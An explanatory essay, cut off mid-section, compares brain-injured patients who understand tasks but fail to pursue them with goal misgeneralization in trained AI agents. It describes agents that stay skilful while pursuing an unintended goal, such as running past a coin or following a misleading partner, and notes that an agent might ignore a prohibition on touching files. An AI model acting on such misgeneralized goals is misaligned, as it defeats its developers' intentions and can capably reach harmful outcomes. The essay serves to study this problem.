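# Whether competence and goal-directed control are separable in minds and in learned models

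## Competence, goals and the question of whether they separate

Doing something well takes knowledge, skill and some process that directs them toward a goal and keeps them on it. Neurologists have described patients who keep most of their abilities after a brain injury but can no longer direct them reliably. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals and values their developers intend, worry about trained systems that stay skilful while pursuing the wrong goal. It is not clear whether evidence about one problem bears on the other, even though the two sound alike.

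*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people with traumatic injuries to the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, but had severe trouble completing several simple, open-ended tasks in 15 to 30 minutes. Such a patient can correctly explain a list of errands and its rules, such as spending as little as possible, and still come back with errands undone because one of them took up the time. Shallice and Burgess could rule out poor memory and poor motivation. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* (Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues, 2011) describes a later study of 60 patients, in which Burgess and collaborators concluded that people with damage at the very front of the frontal lobes "did not do what they intended to do", although they could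 learn the rules, form a plan and say afterwards what they should have done.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

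The patient and the program fail in different ways, so "skill without the right goal" does not describe both. The patient has the right goal, in the sense that he can state it and means to carry it out, but it doesn't govern what he does. The program's behavior is governed very effectively by the wrong thing.

### Competence and the parts of goal-directed control

Competence here means the knowledge and skills a person or system can use when given a task and engaged with it. AI writers usually call these "capabilities". In a testing room, the examiner chooses the task, explains the rules and says when to start, so a good score shows what the patient can do once someone else has done those things. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines capability similarly. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there quickly,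 compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a better-worded instruction or a little extra training. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional, and it doesn't specify how quick the tuning must be, but it does include abilities that a model has without currently showing them.

Competence also has more than one part. Psychologists distinguish stored knowledge from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, which they measure with puzzles such as completing a matrix of shapes. A patient might keep stored knowledge and lose some fluid intelligence, and a report of "preserved intelligence" may be based on tests of either.

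Goal-directed control covers the processes that select, start, maintain and update behaviour so that it serves a goal. It has at least three parts, and in everyday life each sometimes fails while the others work.

Goal content is the outcome a person or system is pursuing. A taxi driver who mishears the address sets off at once, concentrates throughout and drives expertly to the wrong street. Researchers disagree about how much the word "goal" should imply when applied to machines. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour amount to performing some task well; the model need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the stricter term "internally-represented goals" for cases where a system consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured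 set of outcomes. The coin-game program has a goal in the looser sense, but watching it run to the right is not enough to show whether it has one in the stricter sense, because that depends on what happens inside the network.

Goal maintenance is keeping a goal active throughout a task, despite distraction and delay. It fails when, for example, someone opens a laptop to check a train time, reads the news for twenty minutes and shuts the laptop without looking up the train. The review *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes a proposed explanation, in which an active goal biases attention and processing towards whatever is relevant to it, and more automatic responses take over when the goal is inactive or too weak.

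Healthy people also show goal neglect, which means failing to act on a requirement that one understands and can state. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each and let nobody start until they could give the correct response for every rule. Participants still scored below 25% on more than a quarter of the rules, and in about two thirds of those cases they could recall the rule correctly at the end. Duncan and colleagues attribute this partly to how people turn instructions into a working mental programme before the task begins, because people neglect a rule more when the instructions contain more other rules, even rules they know they can ignore for now. Success in using the rules also correlated at 0.57 with a test of fluid intelligence. This makes it harder to separate competence cleanly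 from control, because it suggests that one kind of competence and the holding of task rules draw on much the same ability.

Goal initiation is starting to act on a goal without being prompted. A man lying on the sofa knows he wants to ring the dentist but does not ring. When his wife hands him the phone, he makes the appointment without difficulty.

Real cases often involve both maintenance and initiation, usually because the intention has to be carried out after a delay. Volle and colleagues give the examples of asking Paul for his book the next time one meets him and of remembering a meeting with Paul at five o'clock. Both intentions have to be maintained over the interval, but meeting Paul prompts the first, whereas without an alarm the person has to initiate the second unprompted. Shallice and Burgess argued that their patients could not reactivate earlier intentions after a delay when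 nothing in front of them signalled what to do. That could be a failure of maintenance or of initiation, depending on whether the intention was lost or only dormant.

### Losing a goal and having the wrong one

AI researchers usually sort failures in unfamiliar situations into two kinds, and another experiment that Shah and colleagues describe shows both in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, largely by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included them. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent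 in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The agent scored well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Safety researchers care about the distinction mainly because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an incompetent agent risks accidents, while one that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Ngo and colleagues add a point about remedies. An agent might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and another that scores the predicted results. Better predictions will normally reduce blunders, but if the scoring is systematically off, they will make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

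The patient with the errands fits neither category. He can do each errand, so he did not fail for lack of capability in the ordinary sense. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as goal misgeneralization only if it fits some other goal, and nobody supposes that he meant to spend the afternoon in one shop. He lost a goal, or it stopped controlling his behaviour, and no other goal replaced it. This is one reason to be wary of moving straight from clinical cases to the AI literature.

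It is hard to tell a lost goal from a wrong one by observation alone. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for programs, based on whether the path an agent took is more probable if it was optimizing some reward or if it was following a fixed routine that optimizes nothing. An agent that earns low reward on a path that looks purposeful counts as having a wrong goal. By this test, ten minutes of the patient's afternoon might well count as the behavior of a man whose goal is to browse. We can rule that out mainly because he can tell us what he was trying to do, which a game-playing program cannot.

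Losing a goal is often the milder failure, because the task just stays undone, but it can be harmful when the goal is a prohibition. *A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist* (D'Esposito, 2023) retells the case of a man with frontal lobe damage who had to limit how much water he drank because of a medical condition. Staff told him not to drink and not to go near the water fountain. Within minutes he was at the fountain, and when someone asked what he had just heard, he repeated the instruction. His failure to follow it was enough to put him at risk, even without any other impairment. An AI agent told to leave certain files alone could fail in the same way.

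### The frontal lobes and the basal ganglia

The frontal lobes are the front part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Their rear portion controls movement, and the larger region in front of it, behind the forehead, is the prefrontal cortex. D'Esposito says the prefrontal cortex keeps goals and relevant information active so that a person can act on them instead of just reacting to whatever is in view. His example is a colleague whose golf ball has landed behind a bush. The colleague has to keep in mind where the hidden green is, the rule against kicking the ball into the open, and the long-term goal of staying healthy by playing golf. D'Esposito thinks different parts of the prefrontal cortex hold goals at different levels of abstraction, though he concedes that the exact arrangement is still disputed.

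The first evidence that the prefrontal cortex holds information came from monkeys. Researchers hid a piece of food, made the animal wait, and found prefrontal neurons that stayed active through the delay. Another experiment, by Joaquin Fuster, bears more directly on separability. He cooled the prefrontal cortex to disrupt it and recorded from a visual region, where neurons that had responded only to green now responded equally to any colour. So the prefrontal cortex influences skills that depend on other regions, which is roughly what one would expect if control and competence were distinct. But removing the control also made the skill less precise, which a clean separation would not predict.

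The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the brain, linked in loops with the frontal lobes, that help to select and start actions. Damage to them can therefore disturb goal-directed behaviour even when the cortex is intact. Chemical changes can also disturb it. D'Esposito cites a 1979 study in which depleting dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' working memory as severely as a frontal lesion, and dopaminergic drugs reversed the impairment. For reasons like these, *Neuropsychology of prefrontal cortex* warns against treating "frontal" and "executive" (the usual word for planning and control functions) as synonyms.

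The clinical literature is also thinner than its reputation suggests. In *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) searched for work on patients who describe a sensible course of action and then fail to carry it out, a pattern also known as the knowing-doing dissociation. They found 28 relevant documents. Only seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and many of the later articles were position pieces citing the same few old cases or each other. Much of the argument therefore rests on a handful of patients, though this doesn't make the old cases wrong.

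### How networks acquire skills and goals

A neural network consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training usually works by gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error on some examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that helps, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a reward function scores its behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the system does not need correct answers to copy.

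Both procedures select for behaviour that did well during training, and neither writes a goal into the network. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the weights can do equally well in training but behave differently in new conditions. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward as long as the coin was at the end. Which goal a network learns depends partly on what its design makes easier to learn and partly on chance.

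Some systems are built to keep competence and goals separate. Ngo and colleagues give the example of PlaNet, an agent with one learned model of how its surroundings change and another that predicts reward. In principle, an engineer could change the reward model and leave the other alone. A large language model, the kind of network behind current chatbots, has no such division. Its developers first train it on a large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that they then refine it with selected examples and with rewards, some based on human preferences and others on automatic checks of mathematics or computer code. The same report attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to this second stage, so the two stages do not separate competence from goals. Developers change both in one set of weights, often at the same time.

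An AI agent is a model combined with software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory store and a web browser and lets it work through a task in many steps. It typically gets its goal from written instructions. A language model by itself computes nothing until it receives text, and in an agent the scaffolding keeps supplying that text. The scaffolding, which is outside the network, therefore does part of the job of initiating goals, much as an examiner does for a patient in a testing room.

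### The question in three parts

Soares holds in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment. On this view, once an AI system's skills begin to work in situations far from those in training, the goals its developers tried to instil will not carry over with them.

Whether minds and machines support that view depends on three questions. The first is whether competence and the parts of goal-directed control are separable in people, so that an injury can damage one and spare another. The second is whether training can separate them in neural networks. The third is which of them generalizes further, and this needs its own evidence because two things can be separable without one being more robust. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate around Soares's claim, sets out a case for the opposite ordering, in which alignment generalizes further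 than capabilities. Brain lesions don't test Soares's claim directly, because a lesion changes the person and the claim is about a system that meets a changed world. Testing it requires comparing how well skills and goals each hold up as the situation moves away from training.

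## Patients who understand a task and fail to carry it out

Shallice and Burgess designed two tests for the three patients in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*. The patients had to choose what to work on and when to move on, decisions an examiner usually makes.

### The six-element and multiple-errands tests

In the six-element test, the patient has 15 minutes to divide between six simple tasks. He may switch tasks at any time, subject to a few rules about their order and the sharing of time. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes an adapted version with two tasks of each of three kinds (naming pictures, doing arithmetic and taking dictation). The score is the number of tasks the patient attempts while following the rules, so a patient who did flawless arithmetic for the whole period would score one out of six.

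For the multiple-errands test, Shallice and Burgess sent people with a list of errands to a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. Some errands were trivial, such as buying a brown loaf or a packet of fruit pastilles. Others took more thought, such as collecting the information needed to send a postcard, or being at a particular place at a set time. The examiner records each broken rule and omission. According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, this test predicts trouble in everyday life better than conventional tests do. It is also slow and expensive, needs the consent of local shops, and is hard to repeat exactly elsewhere.

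The patients typically had trouble with both tests because they spent too long on individual tasks. Two of the three nevertheless did well on a variety of other tests that clinicians use to detect frontal damage, such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, producing as many words as possible that begin with a given letter, and joining numbered and lettered circles in alternating order. The clearest evidence therefore comes from only two people, and drawing conclusions from so few cases raises statistical problems. Traumatic injuries like theirs also often damage connections well beyond the visible wound, so damage to the frontal lobes may not be the only cause.

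### What a high IQ can hide

The Wechsler scales, the IQ tests clinicians use most, average a person's scores on varied subtests, several of which draw on vocabulary and other stored knowledge. Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, argued that this average could hide a real loss. He and Burgess tested three patients of the kind people cite as proof that frontal damage does not affect intelligence. Their Wechsler IQs were between 126 and 130, roughly the top five per cent of the population. On the Culture Fair, a set of geometric puzzles that measures fluid intelligence, they scored 30 points lower on average.

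A clinician who saw only a score near 100 would have no reason to suspect damage, because it looks like a loss only when compared with the other score. In a second group, of seven people with head injuries mainly to the frontal lobes, Duncan found Culture Fair IQs 11 points below those of healthy people with the same background and reading ability. The samples are tiny. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, note that a published comparison by Duncan's group found the gap between the two kinds of IQ in three frontal patients and in none of five patients with damage elsewhere, but consider this too few people to generalize from.

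Still, the 1991 patients were described as having "good intelligence" on the basis of Wechsler scales. Given this result, their scores are good evidence that they kept their knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they could still solve new problems as well as before.

### Goal neglect

Duncan's larger project began with bedside observations. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without raising it. The British psychologist Alan Baddeley gave a patient scissors and string and asked him not to cut yet. The patient started cutting at once, and when someone pointed this out, he carried on, saying "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

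Duncan explained this as a failure to select a goal. At any moment a person has many things he could do, some suggested by his current aims and others by his surroundings. Sometimes he should respond to his surroundings instead of continuing with his plans. A man who goes into the kitchen to make breakfast should change his plans if the cat has just released a live bird there. In an experiment, though, the examiner's instructions should outweigh nearly everything else, and if they don't, the person is not weighing his options properly.

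Incidents like Luria's are too rare and unpredictable for systematic study, so Duncan needed a task that would produce them on demand. On each trial, 13 pairs of letters and numbers flash up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The person has to read aloud the letters on one side, left or right, and ignore the numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears briefly in the middle. A plus means "watch the right from now on" and a minus means "watch the left". Someone who neglects this last requirement keeps reading from the original side, although he can explain what the sign means.

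In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) report that this kind of neglect was extremely common after frontal lesions. Among healthy people, it occurred mostly in those with low general intelligence scores. Neglect appeared when the task was new, when people got little feedback about their errors, and when they had to meet several requirements at once.

Forgetting the rules is unlikely to explain people's low scores. In the later five-rule experiment, rule-following had a 0.57 correlation with fluid intelligence, and this figure did not change when Duncan and colleagues left out every rule that a participant could not describe correctly at the end. Ordinary memory tests predicted fluid intelligence less well, with correlations of 0.38 for repeating strings of digits and 0.35 for remembering words while checking sums.

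The evidence that even unneeded rules increase neglect comes from a 2008 experiment, which *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) describes in detail. People saw two digits inside coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in colour or form but not both, they had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they had to do nothing. Half the participants also learned to add up digits that appeared without shapes, but the experimenters then told them that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment, so both groups did the same task. The group with the extra instruction was much more likely to neglect a rule, typically by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

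Duncan's group first concluded that all the instructions for a task compete for space in one limited mental model, and that weak ones drop out. Bhandari and Duncan revised this after giving 32 adults tasks with two separate parts and adding rules to one part or the other. Extra rules increased neglect within the same part but had no effect on the other. The total number of instructions therefore matters less than whether people can divide them into chunks and consult only the relevant one.

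They also found that neglect took shape over the first few trials and then stabilized, which suggests that goal neglect is not purely a failure to maintain a goal. A person whose behaviour never follows a rule has failed to turn the instruction into a working goal, rather than losing the goal partway through. In *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, Biondo (2018) found signs of both problems. Early errors looked like failures to set up the task, while later ones looked more like lapses in watching for the moment when a rule applied. People made more errors, and made them later, when they had practised for a long time and the critical moment was rare. These later lapses resemble those of the errand patient, who has plenty of time to get absorbed in one shop and nothing to remind him of the others.

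### Are goal maintenance and problem solving one faculty?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on all of them. Fluid intelligence tests are the best single measures of *g*. Duncan and colleagues proposed in 1996 that *g* largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes, particularly the process that activates task requirements.

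The argument is roughly that any task requires a person to assemble a set of requirements and apply each one at the right moment. Familiar tasks demand little of this because people can do them mostly by habit. Unfamiliar puzzles demand much more, because each problem needs a new series of steps, and so do tasks with several new rules. People who are bad at assembling and applying requirements should therefore do badly at both, whether they were born that way or had a stroke. This would explain why frontal patients lose points on the Culture Fair and neglect goals, and why healthy people with low Culture Fair scores neglect goals too.

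If Duncan is right, the errand patient's competence is only partly intact. He kept his stored knowledge and practised skills, but he lost his ability to solve new problems along with his control, because the two were largely the same thing.

The correlations alone don't establish this. A correlation of 0.57 means that differences in fluid intelligence account for about a third of the differences in rule-following. Correcting for the imprecision of both tests raises the correlation to 0.69, but the share explained is still less than half. A separate ability to hold on to goals could explain much of the rest. A better test is whether patients with frontal damage do worse than their fluid intelligence would predict.

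### Card sorting and the Hotel task

Roca, Parr and colleagues ran this test in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), using a method called covarying. On a graph with everyone's fluid intelligence along the bottom and their card-sorting performance up the side, a line through the points gives the card-sorting score to expect at each level of fluid intelligence. If patients fall on the same line as healthy people, only further to the left, their poor card sorting is what one would expect of anyone with a fluid intelligence score that low. If they fall below the line, something else is wrong as well.

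The first experiment compared 44 patients with frontal lesions with 33 healthy people of similar age and reading ability. The patients' mean Culture Fair IQ was 91, against 104 for the controls. On average, the patients made about 13 errors in card sorting, against 8, and produced 34 words in the word-generation test (verbal fluency), against 42. Adjusting for IQ essentially eliminated the card-sorting gap and left the fluency gap just short of statistical significance. The card-sorting test therefore seems to have measured mainly a general loss of ability, although clinicians have used it for decades to measure a specific frontal function.

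A subgroup of 21 patients then took more tests, including the Hotel task, which Tom Manly and colleagues had developed in 2002 as a more realistic version of the six-element test. Participants have 15 minutes to try five activities that a hotel employee might do: compiling bills, sorting coins for charity, looking up telephone numbers, sorting conference labels and proofreading. Each would take longer than 15 minutes to finish, so the aim is to do some of all five. Participants can check the time by lifting the cover from a clock on the desk. They must also remember to press a button to open the hotel's garage doors after 6 minutes and close them after 12.

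Roca and colleagues took three minutes per activity as ideal and added up the seconds by which each person departed from it. Someone who spent the whole period on the coins would score 1,440, for being 720 seconds over on one activity and 180 seconds under on each of the other four. The patients averaged 585 and the controls 319. This time the deficit remained after controlling for fluid intelligence, which correlated only weakly with performance on this task (0.25, compared with 0.61 for card sorting).

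Deficits also remained in four other tests after accounting for fluid intelligence. One was the Hayling test, in which people must suppress the obvious ending to a sentence and give a word that makes no sense there. Another asked them to notice when a character in a story had said something tactless. Roca and colleagues suggest that all five tests require people to step back from one context and take up another, as when a person stops sorting coins to think about the whole 15 minutes, but they describe this as little more than a hint. The patients who did worst relative to their fluid intelligence tended to have larger lesions at the very front of the right frontal lobe.

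Covarying for fluid intelligence can show that two losses go together but not that one caused the other, and a single lesion could have harmed card sorting and fluid intelligence by separate routes. If fluid intelligence is measured imperfectly, covarying also removes too little of its effect, so some of the remaining Hotel deficit might reflect the general loss. This is unlikely to explain much of the deficit, because fluid intelligence had so little to do with Hotel performance. The same contrast between card sorting and the Hotel task has since appeared in other patient groups, including people with schizophrenia (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014, *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*).

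So Duncan's inference holds for some frontal tests but not for the one that most resembles the errands. Duncan was an author of all these papers, so the evidence against his inference comes largely from his own laboratory.

In Manly's original study, patients did better when an occasional sound interrupted them, which is a clue to what goes wrong. The sound contained no information about coins or telephone numbers, so the patients must already have had the knowledge and the intention. The sound gave the intention another chance to affect what they did.

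### Three lifelike tasks that don't go together

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, give good reasons to doubt that the Hotel task measures goal maintenance, an assumption one would naturally make in concluding from the task that goal maintenance is separate from fluid intelligence.

The study compared 32 patients with 30 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients had long-standing lesions in many parts of the cortex, mostly from tumours and strokes. The study excluded people with traumatic injuries like those of the 1991 patients. Everyone first took the Culture Fair intelligence test, on which the patients averaged 96 and the controls 107. They then did three tasks meant to resemble everyday life or part of it.

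The first was a shorter Hotel task. People had nine minutes for three sorting activities and ideally would spend 180 seconds on each. After every seven items there was a small interruption, either within the activity (such as a yellow sheet to put on the same pile as the last one) or outside it (such as an instruction to point to a window). Smith and colleagues hoped to learn which kind would help, but the kind people got made no difference.

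The second task, Situations, consisted of twelve short stories about everyday life. After each story, the person answered three questions, one about social judgement, one about emotion and one about a practical decision, choosing the best of three answers to each.

The third, Switch Time, isolated one possible cause of failure in the Hotel task, that patients become so immersed in an activity that they find it hard to leave. A picture and an incomplete word appeared together, and people judged either whether the pictured object would fit in a shoebox or whether the letter "a" would complete the word. The rounded corners of a small square showed which judgement to make. The square changed after 4, 6 or 12 trials, and the test measured how much worse people coped with a change after 12 trials than after 4.

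| Measure | Patients | Controls | *p* before covarying | *p* after covarying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel: total deviation from 180 seconds per activity | 335 s | 158 s | .002 | .013 |
| Situations: proportion of errors | .17 | .12 | .008 | .039 |
| Situations: time to a correct answer | 10.5 s | 7.0 s | .002 | .016 |
| Switch Time: extra errors after a long run | .08 | .02 | .101 | .075 |
| Switch Time: extra delay after a long run | 0.66 s | 0.00 s | below .001 | .001 |

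The *p* values give the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, and values below .05 are conventionally considered significant. Four of the five gaps were significant, and all four remained so after covariate adjustment. In the Hotel task, each extra second spent on one activity is a second too few on another. The patients misallocated about 168 of their 540 seconds, and the controls about 79.

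On the Switch Time measure, healthy people took no longer to change after a long run than after a short one, whereas patients were two thirds of a second slower after the long run. This looks like direct evidence of immersion, but the patients were slow on every kind of trial, so twelve trials also took them longer. The researchers had also deliberately made the change in the square hard to notice, so some patients may have missed the signal rather than had trouble leaving the old task.

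Patients who did badly on one of the three tasks did not generally do badly on the others, which suggests that the tasks do not all depend on one control function. Among the patients, correlations between measures ranged from −0.33 to 0.43, and the only significant one was between slowness in Situations and slowness to switch. When Smith and colleagues averaged each person's two sessions of the Hotel task, its median correlation with the other measures was 0.08.

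The failures did not share a location in the brain either. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task, tended to have lower fluid intelligence, as measured by Culture Fair IQ (a correlation of −0.53). But damage to that network did not significantly predict performance on any of the lifelike tasks. Smith and colleagues had also suspected the default mode network, which is active during mind-wandering and when people imagine scenes, because managing nine minutes of activity might require a sense of the wider situation. Damage there did not predict performance either. The six patients who did worst relative to their fluid intelligence had lesions scattered across the brain. In 2010, the worst cases among patients with frontal lesions had clustered at the front of the frontal lobes, but they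 did not do so among the 14 patients with purely frontal lesions here, though that is a small sample.

Smith and colleagues conclude that these tasks probably don't measure a special kind of control. A lifelike task requires many abilities, and damage to any of them can impair performance. In the Hotel task, one patient might forget about the other activities, another might misjudge how much time had passed, and a third might sort so slowly that he never felt ready to move on. They would all get the same bad score. On this view, the tasks are good at detecting a problem but poor at identifying its cause.

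This is a serious problem for using Hotel scores as evidence about separability. A deficit that remains after adjusting for fluid intelligence shows that something else has gone wrong, but that something could be slow reading. A weaker case for one shared function remains, however, because with 32 patients a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the study could easily have missed a modest common factor. In the 2010 study, Roca and colleagues also correlated the residual scores on five tests after adjusting for fluid intelligence. When they pooled patients and controls, all ten correlations were positive, with a median of 0.30, but the median among the patients alone was only 0.14.

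Smith and colleagues also accept that extensive testing might identify why a particular patient fails. Shallice and Burgess had attempted this with their checks on each person, and a group average does not refute an explanation worked out one patient at a time. The average does mean that, without those checks, a bad score on an errands test is little evidence about a patient's goals.

### How much of frontal control is fluid intelligence?

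Shallice, Lisa Cipolotti and others in London dispute Duncan's other claim, that fluid intelligence explains most failures on the standard frontal tests. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) tested 39 frontal patients and 46 healthy people. The patients produced 31 words in the fluency test, while the healthy group produced 50. The patients also took 154 seconds on the Stroop test, compared with 125 for the healthy group. This test requires people to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Both differences remained after controlling for fluid intelligence.

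The Stroop result matters because the test requires people to follow a simple instruction against the strong habit of reading, which makes it a small test of goal maintenance. However, the whole deficit came from patients with damage on the left, who took 180 seconds. Those with damage on the right took 114 seconds, which was faster than the healthy average. The left side of the brain usually handles language, and the patients as a group were worse than controls at naming, so trouble finding words may explain part of the delay. There were also only ten patients on each side.

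The fluency results are harder to reconcile with the 2010 findings, in which the gap shrank and was no longer significant. The choice of patients may explain some of the disagreement. Roca and colleagues point out that their patients' lesions were relatively far forward, and that only two of the patients with damage to the outer surface of the left frontal lobe had much damage to an area near its rear that many earlier fluency studies would have included. The London patients were also tested much sooner after injury, about three months on average, while most of Roca's had had years to recover. The two studies also used different tests of fluid intelligence, one the Culture Fair and the other twelve problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices.

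The two groups also disagree about where fluid intelligence resides. Cipolotti and colleagues gave the Raven's problems to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Only the patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, especially those with damage on the right. The 81 patients with damage elsewhere did not, which would be unexpected if a network that includes parietal regions were responsible. Involvement of the multiple-demand network made no difference to scores. The apparent contradiction with Smith and colleagues may arise because the two teams measured that involvement differently. Smith and colleagues used the volume of damage within the network. Cipolotti and colleagues used the share of each lesion that fell within it, which is higher for a small lesion wholly inside the network than for a large one that extends beyond it but destroys more of it.

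The London results support separability more than Duncan's account does. Fluid intelligence suffered most from damage to the right side of the brain, while fluency and Stroop performance suffered most from damage to the left in patients whose Raven's scores did not differ by side. This pattern suggests that there are several control processes, and that injury can impair each without the others. Duncan's account, by contrast, has one main process that adapts to whatever the current step requires.

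There is at least agreement about the Hayling test. It takes a few minutes and doesn't involve visiting shops or watching a clock. The person only has to follow an unusual instruction when a familiar answer comes readily to mind. Cipolotti and colleagues treat the test as drawing on processes distinct from fluid intelligence, and in 2010 it was one of the tests on which Roca and colleagues found that frontal patients did worse than healthy people with similar fluid intelligence.

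## Patients who act only when prompted by people or objects

The patients in Shallice and Burgess's study started their errands readily but then got stuck in one of them. Some people with damage to the basal ganglia never start tasks on their own, although they can do most things well once someone tells them to.

### Auto-activation deficit

Dominique Laplane, a neurologist in Paris, described the first case of auto-activation deficit in 1981. After a wasp sting, his patient did nothing spontaneously and reported an empty mind, despite having no muscle weakness and a surprisingly intact intellect. Laplane inferred that the brain has a system for starting its own activity and that this system had failed. Neurologists now also call the condition athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation.

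*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes then damaged both his caudate nuclei, which are part of the basal ganglia. He still gave some of his lectures, as a routine, and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. In seven years of appointments, he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the first question, then answered it briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

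Habib also retells the case of a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning and found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she lay on a beach while the shade of her umbrella moved away, and she was badly sunburnt when they came back. The Marseille team that examined her noted that her activities also tended to stop unless someone kept them going, so the condition affects goal maintenance as well as initiation.

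The sight of another person can be a prompt, even without an instruction. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* (2005) describes a man with two brain tumours, the larger pressing on his basal ganglia, who dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes and stopped. As he sank, he knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he didn't kick. Then his daughter jumped in after him, and he swam up when he saw her. The article suggests that other people's words and faces reach the frontal lobes by a route that bypasses the damage. This would explain why prompting works, though it is more a sketch than a tested theory.

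It is unclear how intact these patients' competence is. The professor had a high level of intellectual functioning, normal concentration and an excellent memory, but he failed the card-sorting test badly and had not found even the first rule after 50 attempts. We can't tell from his score why he failed. He may have lost some fluid intelligence, as lower fluid intelligence mostly accounted for poor card sorting among the frontal patients whom Roca and colleagues tested. But the examiner says only whether each answer is right or wrong, so the patient has to come up with possible rules himself, and someone who has no thoughts unless prompted might fail for that reason alone.

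### Is there still a goal to start?

Some patients are like the man on the sofa who wants to ring the dentist but doesn't. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, describe people with "adynamia", who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin. These patients seem to still have goals and to lack only initiation.

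It is less clear whether patients with auto-activation deficit have goals that they fail to act on. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, showed no sign of wanting anything. He could go more than 24 hours without asking for food, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. If he had no desires, he had no goal to start on, and "failure of initiation" is the wrong description. However, Scientific American reports that patients do feel hunger and pain but don't respond, and that the woman on the beach felt the heat.

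Patients' own statements are a poor way to settle this. The patients volunteer almost nothing, so someone has to ask them, and a question is itself a prompt. Asking a man whether he is hungry might produce the thought the question was meant to detect.

Neurologists disagree about the mechanism too. Laplane thought the basal ganglia supply a general activating signal, without which the frontal cortex is underactive. Scans of his patients showed somewhat reduced blood flow in the frontal cortex, but a scan of the police officer showed normal flow there. Habib thinks the fault is more specific, and that the emotional value of a thing no longer leads the patient to act.

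### Squeezing on request and squeezing for money

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, used a hand grip that measures force to look for the missing step. They tested 13 patients with auto-activation deficit. All had damage on both sides of the brain to the striatum and the pallidum, roughly the input and the main output of the basal ganglia. They compared these patients with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Parkinson's depletes dopamine in the striatum and often causes apathy.

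In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze. In the other, people chose their own force, and the amount of money they could win depended on it. Such tasks usually pay in proportion to force, so if €10 is at stake, a full-strength squeeze earns €10 and a half-strength squeeze earns €5 (Pessiglione, 2021, *Computational fingerprinting*). Schmidt and colleagues also recorded skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and gives a rough measure of emotional response.

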